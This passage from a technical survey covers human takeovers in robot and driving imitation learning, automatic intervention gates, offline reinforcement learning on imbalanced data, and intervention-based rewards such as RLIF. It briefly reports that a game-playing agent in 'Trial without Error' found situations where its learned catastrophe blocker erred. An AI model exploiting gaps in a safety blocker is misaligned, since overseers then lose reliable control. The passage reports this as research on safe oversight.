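This fits the humanoid result because the two groups measured delay from different points. Zhu and colleagues measured how long the overseer waited after errors began to build up, while Zhao and colleagues measured from the start of the run, when nothing had gone wrong yet.

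To judge the timing of takeovers without retraining a policy, Zhao and colleagues measure how much of the expert's effort goes into the missing skill. They take a successful run as a reference and mark the part in which the robot needs that skill. They then match each expert recording to the reference, allowing for differences in speed, and calculate

$$Q=\frac{\text{expert actions that match the marked part}}{\text{all expert actions kept}}$$

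An action counts toward $Q$ only if the robot's state is also close to the reference state. If the expert records 200 actions and 50 of them match the new grasp in the reference, $Q$ is 25%. An early takeover lowers $Q$ by including routine steps. A late one can also lower it, because the expert first has to undo the failure while the robot is in states that the reference run never reached.

The automatic gate monitors the policy's internal features using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies. Its initial threshold is set from runs in familiar conditions, then adjusted according to what the expert does after each takeover. If the expert has to repair an error first, the takeover was late, so the system lowers the threshold and hands control to the expert sooner in the next run.

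The experiments compared four ways of collecting data in 15 combinations of task and model, always with the same number of expert actions. The averages below are calculated from the individual results.

| Data collection | Average success after retraining |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeovers triggered by failure | 47% |
| Diff-DAgger, an earlier automatic gate | 52% |
| Their gate with adjusted threshold | 70% |

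Takeovers triggered by failure did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. The averages are close only because complete demonstrations failed every time on one task, where failure-triggered takeovers reached a 63% success rate. Zhao and colleagues call the failure-triggered method human-gated DAgger, but in simulation a fixed rule decided when to take over and a program supplied the corrections. A person who sees trouble coming would step in sooner, so the result is stronger evidence against late takeovers than against human overseers.

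When a real robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it in, human-gated takeovers worked better than complete demonstrations, and the new gate worked best. These results come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than a full set would be. But the ranking makes sense, because the policy mainly lacked the last step, and in complete demonstrations the expert put much of the effort into picking up and passing the cable.

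The supervision measure predicted success fairly well. Within each simulated combination, Zhao and colleagues ranked the four methods by $Q$ and by success, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72. A correlation across only four methods means little by itself, but it was positive in 14 of the 15 combinations. On one stacking task, however, failure-triggered takeovers had a slightly lower $Q$ than complete demonstrations (53.7% against 54.7%) but led to much higher success (76% against 58%).

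These success rates were all measured in changed conditions, so they don't show whether better timing helped or harmed the robot in familiar ones. Every method also trained on the same proportion of original data, which should help preserve the old skills.

### When the overseer hands control back

When a takeover ends also matters. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi automate both the start and the end of takeovers for a two-armed robot. Their system stores the camera images from the training runs with the actions that followed each one. While the robot works, the system looks up similar images and checks whether the policy's planned actions resemble the stored ones. If the images or the actions match poorly in two consecutive checks, the operator takes over. The policy keeps planning in the background and regains control once two consecutive plans match.

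The two decisions use different parts of the memory. While the policy is in control, the system searches only around the current stage of the task, because a similar image from another stage could call for a different action. While the operator is in control, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have moved the task to another stage. In tests, removing the check on actions made the system less reliable at handing control back, because the scene could look normal again before the policy's planned actions were sensible.

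A person who hands back control by pressing a button may do so too late, and the recording then includes actions the policy could already perform. Tang and Zhi argue that this extra data dilutes the correction. In their training, new takeover data makes up a fixed third of the samples. A ten-second recovery recorded alone fills that third, but if the recording also includes five seconds of routine work, the recovery's share of all training samples falls from 33% to 22%.

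After two rounds on seven tasks, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic switching and to 68.6% with manual switching. The automatic system averaged 123 seconds of operator control per task, against 180 for the manual one. But the two systems also differed in when the operator took over, and no experiment isolated the effect of the tail. When the robot had to pack a towel into a box, the automatic system used more operator time than the manual one (112 seconds against 83) and still succeeded more often (84% against 60%). Shorter recordings can't explain that difference, though it could be chance, since each score comes from only 25 trials.

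The tail is also the part of a correction that contains ordinary states. Tang and Zhi can do without it because the other two-thirds of their samples come from earlier data, including complete demonstrations. Without such replay, which prevented the collapse in *RECALL*, cutting the tail would remove some of the little ordinary behaviour in the training data.

### Corrections and complete demonstrations

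The two studies' results on complete demonstrations seem to conflict. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, complete demonstrations usually beat failure-triggered takeovers. In *AutoIntervene*, they raised average success to only 56.0%, less than even manually timed takeovers did.

Part of the explanation is where the demonstrations started. Zhao and colleagues recorded theirs in the changed conditions that the policy had trouble with, so every demonstration included the missing skill. Tang and Zhi recorded theirs from the usual starting positions, so those demonstrations, like the extra laps in the kart game, probably taught little about recovering from mistakes.

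The takeovers also differed. In the simulations, a rule triggered the takeover only after a failure, and the expert then finished the whole task. Tang and Zhi's operators could step in as soon as something looked wrong and handed control back afterwards, so the correction itself could make up more of their recordings.

Unequal budgets do not explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues matched the number of expert actions. Tang and Zhi's extra demonstrations did worse than the automatic takeovers even though they took nearly four times as long, which should have favoured them.

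Both results therefore fit the idea that expert time is most useful when it goes into something the policy cannot yet do. But the studies also used different tasks and robots, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Which states automatic gates select

Earlier automatic gates rely on different warning signs, so they collect corrections in different states. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the policy's action would differ too much from the expert's, so it can select states where no failure is near. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and also measures how much they disagree with one another, which they tend to do where training data is thin. ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines a measure of how unfamiliar the state is with an estimate of whether the robot will complete the task, so it can also select familiar states in which the robot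 tends to get stuck. Diff-DAgger works with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and treats a high training loss as a sign that the state is unfamiliar.

A gate that measures only unfamiliarity could call in the safety driver on an empty road in strange light, but not when the car drifts towards a kerb that looks like hundreds of others. The data it gathers would still be skewed, but towards unusual states instead of dangerous ones.

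*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* describes a newer gate that learns to imitate the human's rule for stepping in. It requests help when the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and does so less often as the policy improves. This reduces the effort of monitoring, but if the imitation is accurate, the corrections should come from much the same states as when the human decides when to step in.

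False alarms also change the data. Tang and Zhi tested their gate and two earlier ones on one stage of one task, opening the lid of a box. Their own gate never interrupted the robot in ten normal runs. LazyDAgger, which measures disagreement between policy and operator, interrupted eight, and RND-DAgger, which measures novelty, had a false-trigger rate of 90%. Tang and Zhi had adapted both earlier gates to a new kind of policy, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

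Unnecessary takeovers waste an operator's time, but they also record expert actions in ordinary states. In the earlier notation, they make $g$ positive where it might otherwise be zero. *ASKDAGGER* (2025) describes a way to get such data with less effort. When the robot asks for help, it shows the teacher its planned action, and if the teacher accepts it, the action is added to the training data. Even an unnecessary question then produces an approved example. This suits occasional decisions, such as where to grasp an object, better than continuous steering, where the robot would have to ask many times a second.

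### Long takeovers and the policy's own states

The longer an overseer keeps control, the more the robot's situation depends on the overseer's choices. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, point out that this can take the robot far from the states its own policy would reach. If a safety driver takes over near a kerb and then drives for another ten minutes, most of the recording is an ordinary human demonstration. That part adds examples of good driving but doesn't show what to do in the positions the car reaches on its own.

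Their remedy keeps the recorded correction and adds nearby states that the policy might stray into.

1. At points along the correction, they compare the policy's planned actions with the expert's to find the directions in which it tends to err.
2. In simulation, they blend the policy's actions with the expert's in different proportions. From how far the robot strays, they estimate the size of the policy's own error.
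3. They shift the recorded states at random by errors of that size and direction.
4. They label each shifted state with a smooth movement back to the recorded path.

In a simulated task with a flat, three-link arm, ordinary human-gated DAgger reached 79.9% success after one round and 87.3% after five. With the added states, it reached 82.0% and 89.3%, and the average gain over the five rounds was 2.8 percentage points. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, which makes sense because a better policy strays less from the expert's path.

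In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room. The starting policy succeeded in 58.0% of runs, and two rounds of ordinary corrections left it at 58.1%. With the added states, it reached 68.8% after the first round and 63.4% after the second, but the standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the gain after the second round is uncertain. Most failures with ordinary corrections were collisions in the first second of a run, and the corrections covered little of that period.

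Wang and Kantor used a program as the expert, and it carried out only part of its plan before handing back control. Their experiments therefore show that the added states can help, but do not test the long human takeovers that motivated the method. They also had to discard very short corrections, because their policy predicts a whole sequence of actions at a time and a correction shorter than that sequence cannot serve as a training example.

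Some mistakes persist no matter when the correction starts. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to screw a leg into a table top. They chose a takeover point by hand in each failed run and added 40 corrections in each of three rounds. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but some policies still lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. The expert they had learned from also paused and realigned, for a number of steps that depended on an internal count the policies could not see. The policies saw only the last two camera frames, so they could not tell how long they had been lining up the leg. An earlier takeover would not have given them that information.

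## What does offline reinforcement learning do with a lopsided dataset?

Most of the methods so far copy actions, either the overseer's or the car's own. Offline reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy that earns the most reward, using a fixed record and no new trials. It can pick the better of two recorded actions and join the good parts of different runs, so it can use the car's mediocre driving without imitating it. But it cannot find out what happens in states that the record leaves out. Its usual safeguards are also least reliable where data is thin, which in correction data means ordinary driving.

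### Values learned from a fixed record

The method needs a reward for every step. Suppose the car earns 1 for each step it spends safely in its lane and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the total reward the car can expect if it takes that action now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \;\big|\; \text{action } a \text{ in state } s\,\bigr]$$

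The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy would take there.

Q-learning estimates these values by making each one agree with the next. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

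$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum causes trouble when the record lacks some actions. Near the kerb, the record might show the driver braking many times and never accelerating. If braking is worth 5, the network will learn roughly that, but it will also produce an estimate for accelerating, which could happen to be 8. The maximum is then 8, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states, and the policy learns to accelerate. A car that could experiment would try accelerating, hit the kerb and lower its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that a fixed record doesn't allow this correction.

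Actions with only a few samples cause the same problem. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains only one try of one of the other actions, and that try gave 1, that action has the highest average. A learner that picks the action with the highest average can fail this way even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the dataset.

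### Pessimism and closeness

One defence is pessimism, which means marking down actions with little evidence behind them. In the simple choice above, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from each action's average reward:

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With ten actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty subtracted from an action's estimated value is 1.73 if it was tried once and 0.08 if it was tried 500 times. The lucky action's value falls from 1 to −0.73, so the best action now has the highest value, 0.42.

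Counting does not work for camera images, which almost never repeat. Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the record, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour in it, and $y$ is the Q-learning target. The second term is ordinary value learning. To see what the first term does, differentiate the bracket with respect to the value of one action:

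$$\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$$

If accelerating has a value of 3, braking has a value of 2 and the driver always braked, the result is 0.73 for accelerating and −0.73 for braking. Training therefore pushes the value of accelerating down and the value of braking up, with a strength that depends on $\alpha$.

The other defence is to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-learning never uses the value of an unrecorded action. It learns a state value near the top of the range for the recorded actions and uses that in place of the maximum. It then trains the policy by weighted copying, known as advantage-weighted regression, which Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, write (leaving out their own extra weights) as

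$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Bigr]$$

With $\beta = 3$, an action that is 0.5 better than the state's value gets a weight of 4.5, and one that is 0.5 worse gets 0.22. When $\beta$ is zero, the method is behavioural cloning.

### How well the data covers a good policy

Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be that pair's share of the dataset. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

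$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

It is 1 if the data comes from the best policy itself. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy's expected reward by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of samples, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. Keeping this bound fixed takes a number of samples proportional to $C^*$. They also proved a lower limit that applies to every algorithm in the worst case and contains the term $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$, so a cleverer method cannot avoid the dependence. Newer theory, such as *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), still relates performance to how well the data covers the best policy.

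Now take the 395 corrections from the 10,000-step example, of which 24% show ordinary states. A good policy stays out of trouble, so suppose it spends all its time in those states. Then

$$1=\sum_{\text{ordinary}}d^*(s,a)\ \le\ C^*\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\mu(s,a)=0.24\,C^*$$

and $C^*$ is at least 4.2. The bound calls for about four times as many samples as it would with a coefficient of 1.

The real figure is probably much higher, because 4.2 assumes that the ordinary corrections are distributed over the road in proportion to the good policy's time. If cruising down an empty road takes up half of that time but supplies only two of the corrections, the ratio is 99. If it supplies none, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the analysis can leave out some uncovered pairs and add a penalty for the share of time the best policy spends in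 them. That would make the bound useful for a dataset with no roadworks in it, but if ordinary driving were missing, the penalty would cover most of the trip.

If developers keep the 9,605 steps that the car drove by itself, ordinary states make up 95% of the record and the minimum ratio drops to about 1.05. But the ratio also depends on the recorded actions. If the car brakes on time on only one in ten approaches to a junction, the ratio for timely braking there is about 10. If it always brakes late, the ratio is infinite unless the driver's data includes timely braking there. Offline reinforcement learning can cope with mostly bad driving, but the good action has to appear somewhere in the data.

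### Thin data on a quiet road

A penalty based on counts is largest where samples are scarcest, which in correction data means ordinary driving. It can therefore favour driving near the kerb, where there is more data. To use invented numbers, suppose a step in the middle of the lane has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.8, while a step near the kerb has a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. The pessimistic values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the policy would stay near the kerb.

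Conservative Q-learning compares actions within a state, so its penalty does not directly create that preference. But it applies the penalty only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues observe that training never evaluates actions in other states, although the finished policy may reach them. On a road that appears in no correction, neither the rewards nor the penalty have directly shaped the values, and the policy acts on whatever the network extrapolates. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small errors that lead a policy into states that are rare in the data or missing from it are still a practical bottleneck.

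In states with a few samples, $\alpha$ is hard to choose. The conservative guarantee requires an $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a state with $n$ samples. Other things being equal, a state with three samples needs an $\alpha$ ten times as large as one with 300. A single $\alpha$ that is safe on the quiet road is then ten times larger than necessary near the kerb.

Advantage weighting can only reweight the recorded actions, and in ordinary states many of those may come from the end of a recovery. If a state has only one recorded action, changing $\beta$ doesn't change what the policy copies there.

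### One setting for two regions

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single setting works when data coverage is uneven. Their agent had to cross four connected rooms on a grid, and it earned a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the last room and nothing before that. The program that collected the data took the correct step 10% of the time at first and 100% of the time by the end. The dataset therefore contained a lot of bad data from the first room and a little good data from the last.

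With $\alpha = 5$, conservative Q-learning pieced together a way out of the first room, where the data was plentiful but poor. It failed in the last room, where it strayed from the few good examples. With $\alpha = 20$, it followed those examples but also copied the wandering in the first room. The policy needed to stay closer to the data in the last room than in the first.

The same thing happened on a larger task where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. As runs that reached the target became rarer, conservative Q-learning's score fell from about 60 to 20. Sampling the transitions with the largest value errors more often, a common remedy in other settings, lowered the score further. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this sampling changes the apparent behaviour in the data and so adds another mismatch.

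The paper's own method finds the ten most similar states in an auxiliary dataset, averages them and adds the result to the current state as extra input. It had the best final score in 10 of 12 tasks, and its lead in the mazes grew as the data became more imbalanced, although it also failed on the most extreme version. Part of the benefit may come from the auxiliary data, which the rival methods did not have. To use retrieval for the safety driver's car, a developer would need a store of ordinary driving data to search, and could also train on that data directly.

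The four-room data resembles the car's full log, in which ordinary driving is plentiful but mediocre and the driver's recoveries are few but mostly good. A dataset of corrections alone differs because the same person supplies the actions in both regions. Strongly constraining the policy to stay close to the data therefore does less harm, and the main problem is the lack of data from the quiet road.

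Newer methods are designed to avoid the single setting. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives each state its own coefficient and holds the policy close only to high-quality actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces excessive pessimism by learning values from several consecutive recorded steps. Both papers report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets. A coefficient for each state could treat the kerb and the quiet road differently, but it still needs data from both. Learning from longer stretches may help less with corrections that last only five seconds.

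### Few good runs or few ordinary states

In offline reinforcement learning, an imbalanced dataset usually has many bad runs and a few good ones, so the imbalance is in the returns, the total reward of each run. Correction data is imbalanced in its states, because its actions come from a competent driver but in unrepresentative places. Jiang and colleagues studied both kinds of imbalance at once in the four rooms and the mazes, while their other tests mixed random and expert runs.

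Hong and colleagues worked on returns. They built 72 datasets by mixing a small share of good runs into a mass of random movement by simulated walking robots. Closeness to such a record mostly means closeness to bad actions. Their remedy learns a weight $w$ for every recorded step by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda_F\bigl(w(s')-w(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]-\lambda_K D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_w\,\|\,\mathcal{D})$$

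The first term gives more weight to steps with high reward. The second keeps the weights consistent along the robot's path, so that a state cannot get a large weight unless the steps leading into it do too. The third penalises large differences between the weighted dataset $\mathcal{D}_w$ and the original, which stops the weights from concentrating on a few samples.

The table shows scores for a four-legged robot, where 100 is about expert level. Return weighting more often samples whole runs that earned more than expected from their starting point. The combined method starts from return weighting and adds the learned weights.

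| Share of expert data | Whole runs: unweighted | Return weighting | Combined | Short segments: unweighted | Return weighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 | 77.7 | 66.1 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 33.5 |
| 5% | 35.2 | 114.8 | 115.5 | 12.7 | 29.1 | 102.0 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 120.0 | 126.3 | 23.4 | 76.5 | 113.7 |
| 50% | 117.3 | 130.6 | 132.7 | 112.5 | 116.3 | 126.8 |

The segments were 10 to 50 steps long and could start anywhere in a run, so they are the closer match to takeover recordings. Return weighting did worse on them because a segment can have a high return just because it starts in a good position. The same problem would arise with corrections, since a clip that starts beside the kerb will look worse than one that starts in mid-lane, however well the driver steers. The combined method was not always better than no weighting. On segments with 10% expert data for another robot,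 the half-cheetah, it scored 16.4, compared with 24.1 without any weighting.

In principle, learned weights could also shift corrections towards ordinary states, because staying in the lane earns more reward. But the third term discourages large weights on rare samples, and Hong and colleagues did not test this kind of data.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) also mixed random and expert data in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with a million samples in each dataset. Conservative Q-learning performed worse as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. Their remedy groups similar samples by state, action and reward, then gives the smaller groups more weight. It also applies stricter pessimism to unfamiliar actions near the rare samples. In a half-cheetah test with two groups, the smaller group contained 95,346 expert samples and no random ones. The other 4,553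 expert samples were grouped with the 899,100 random ones.

The method clearly beat conservative Q-learning on two of three robots and roughly matched it on the third. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the general pessimism about values, so the reweighting may not account for all of the improvement.

Weighting by rarity, unlike weighting by return, could apply directly to a skew in states. If the developers keep only the corrections, ordinary driving is rarer and would gain weight, but if they keep the full log, the near-failure steps would. In both cases, the weighting requires sensor data that distinguishes the two kinds of state, which the car in the example lacked because it had no kerb sensor.

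### When only a few decisions matter

Whether offline reinforcement learning beats cloning depends partly on how many situations demand one particular action. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, call a state non-critical if a large set of actions $a$ is nearly as good as the best one:

$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

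Here $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and then following the best policy, $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, so most states there are non-critical, while states in a narrow doorway are critical.

They proved that if critical states take up no more than $1/H$ of any policy's time, one form of offline reinforcement learning does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, even on expert data. In non-critical states, rewards help offline reinforcement learning settle quickly on a good enough action, while cloning uses its data to match the expert's exact mixture of actions. The two methods do equally well in critical states.

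Near-failure states are often critical, because only a few actions still avoid the crash. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the theorem allows one critical step in a thousand, but the safety driver's car is near failure in 50 of those thousand. The condition has to hold for every policy, including one that always drives close to the kerb. Correction data also breaks two of the proof's assumptions, that states appear in the data as often as the best policy visits them and that every action is sampled enough times in those states.

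So the theorem does not favour either method here, but its reasoning is still useful. About three-quarters of the corrections come from states where only a narrow range of actions is right and the driver has demonstrated one. Cloning should learn what to do there about as well as reinforcement learning does. Any advantage for reinforcement learning would have to come mainly from the remaining quarter, the ordinary states, where it has the least data.

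A more general pair of bounds in the same paper is less discouraging. If the total reward of a run is at most 1, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{offline RL: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

More data shrinks the whole bound for offline reinforcement learning, but it doesn't shrink the first term of the bound for cloning. That term is probably too large for this dataset, because it allows for bad recorded actions and the driver's corrections are mostly good.

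Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to correction data, in which they recorded the best policy's actions on small grids but changed where the runs started. Cloning did best when the starting positions matched those in the test, but offline reinforcement learning did much better when they didn't. Takeovers also show good actions from unusual starting points. However, a grid run continues towards the goal and may soon join the usual route, while a takeover can end as soon as the car is back in its lane.

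Kumar and colleagues compared behavioral cloning on expert data with conservative Q-learning on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, using three simulated robot-arm tasks. They found that failed attempts were valuable.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 85.7% |

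These results depended on careful tuning, which used only the recorded data. In a maze task with expert data, conservative Q-learning succeeded 20.8% of the time without tuning and 55.9% with it. Cloning succeeded 53.2% of the time.

The robot-arm results support keeping the car's own driving, mistakes included, alongside the corrections. But the noise in those experiments made a scripted expert try many different actions. A trained policy tends to repeat the same mistake, so its log could contain a thousand examples of braking late at a junction and none of braking on time.

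## Can the decision to step in serve as the reward?

Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, and for most robot tasks nobody has written one. A human takeover can supply the reward instead. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, for example, the car has probably just done something wrong, so developers can penalise that step without knowing what the right action was.

Using the decision to step in as the reward works well when overseers reliably object to bad actions, even if they are poor at correcting them. But the policy receives no penalty for a mistake that nobody notices. A takeover also prevents us from seeing how the run would have ended without it, so a method that learns from success and failure has to determine whether the policy or the human was responsible for the result.

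### A penalty for needing rescue

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, turn takeovers into a reward (the name stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback). Each step gets

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the overseer takes over at the next step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this driver learns to head for the obstacle and brake at the last second. With the penalty, the policy learns to avoid situations in which the driver would have to brake.

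Value learning carries the penalty for a takeover back to earlier steps. Suppose a drift towards the kerb always ends in a takeover 50 steps later. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first drifting step has a value of about −0.61, while steering straight has a value near 0. The policy can therefore learn to correct the drift at its start, even if the interventions come too late to demonstrate that correction.

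Training uses every step, including the 9,605 in the driving example that human-gated DAgger discards. The training data also includes the overseer's own actions, but the algorithm doesn't have to imitate them. In ordinary driving, all actions that never lead to a takeover are equally good under this reward.

### How far the policy can fall short

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can be than the best possible one:

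$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\ \le\ \min\bigl\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For DAgger, they derive

$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\ \le\ V^*-V^{\text{exp}}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Each $V$ is a policy's expected total reward on the real task, and the learner never observes this reward. $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the overseer's own driving, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy the overseer judges the car against. The margin $\delta$ is how much worse than the reference policy an action must be before the overseer objects. The learned policy's actions differ from the overseer's on some share of steps and from the reference policy's on another, and $\epsilon$ is the larger share. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

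Suppose the best policy earns 100, the yardstick policy 95 and the overseer 75, with $\delta=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The last term in each bound is then 10, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 15 and DAgger's is at most 35. RLIF's bound is lower because RLIF can benefit from an overseer who can recognize good driving but can't drive well.

However, a lower upper bound does not prove that a policy is better. The DAgger bound also comes from the same model of takeovers, not from the theorem by Ross and colleagues. The proof places the learned policy within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the yardstick and the overseer, so those two can be at most twice that far apart. In the example, the last term is 10, so the gap of 20 is the largest possible. Under the theorem, a judge can therefore be much better than the driver only when the last term is large, and the theorem cannot explain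 the biggest gains in the experiments.

A second result gives the number of samples needed to maximise the takeover reward. This number grows with the coverage coefficient, which is measured here against the overseer's driving.

### Overseers who judge better than they act

Most of the experiments used simulated overseers. In the pen task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to turn a pen to a target position. The overseer used a separate value function to compare its own action with the policy's. It took over with a probability of about 95% if its own action was clearly better, and about 5% otherwise. The table shows success rates after training.

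| Overseer's own success | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88.5% | 42.9% | 73.5% |
| About 40% | 80.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% |
| About 10% | 64.0% | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 77.8% | 35.1% | 54.0% |

RLIF succeeded in 64% of runs even with an overseer who usually failed the task. When takeovers were random, its average success rate was lower than the 54.1% reached by plain behavioural cloning. The policy's success clearly depended on information in the timing of the overseer's takeovers.

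The comparison with human-gated DAgger is harder to interpret. Its overseer took over when the policy's action differed from the overseer's own by more than a threshold, without consulting the value function. Some of RLIF's lead may therefore come from better-informed decisions about when to step in.

In a test with a simulated two-legged walker, RLIF's score depended heavily on the judge. The overseer's own control of the walker scored about 20 in every case, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. RLIF scored 102.9 when the judge's value function came from data at level 110, 66.8 with data from level 60, and 33.6 with data from level 10.

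RLIF did surprisingly well with random takeovers on another task, a one-legged hopper, still averaging 90.9, possibly because Luo and colleagues started each run with expert demonstrations and gave every demonstrated step a reward of 0. Steps from the policy's own runs sometimes got −1, so even random penalties could favour staying near the demonstrations. If so, part of the method's success comes from those demonstrations, which already cover ordinary states.

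A real robot arm trained with RLIF under a person's supervision learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It started from five imperfect demonstrations and succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. The person judged by eye when to step in, so the method does not depend on a simulated value function. But each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the person could see most of what mattered.

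### Blocking catastrophes

The earlier paper *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) also used a person's decisions to step in as training data, but to prevent disasters during training. For about four hours, a person watched a program learn Atari games and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The program still learned from the game's score, with a penalty for blocked actions. A second program then learned to imitate the person's blocking decisions and took over from them.

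When the catastrophes were simple, blocking the program's actions prevented all of them without slowing learning. A comparison program that received penalties but was never blocked kept causing occasional catastrophes, because once it had learned to avoid them, it encountered few new examples and gradually forgot what it had learned. The same could happen to a car trained on takeovers, since takeovers become rarer as it improves.

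Blocking reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them. The game-playing program found situations in which the automatic blocker made mistakes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their approach would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

### Failures that never happen

After a successful rescue, the developers can't find out what the policy would have done next. Suppose the car drifts towards the kerb 100 times. Without intervention, it would hit the kerb 60 times and correct itself 40 times.

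| | Would hit the kerb | Would correct itself |
|---|---|---|
| All drifts | 60 | 40 |
| Driver takes over | 57 | 20 |
| Driver does nothing | 3 | 20 |

The log contains three collisions, all among the 23 drifts without a takeover. That is a collision rate of 13%, although the car's true rate is 60%. If the developers count a run as successful whenever the trip ends well, only 3% of drifts seem to lead to failure. A value function trained on those outcomes would learn that drifting towards the kerb is fairly safe, although the driver prevented most of the collisions by taking over.

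RLIF avoids this error by penalising all 77 takeovers, whatever happens afterwards. It also penalises the 20 needless ones, and it gives a reward of 0 to the three collisions that nobody prevented.

### Splitting the credit by who was in control

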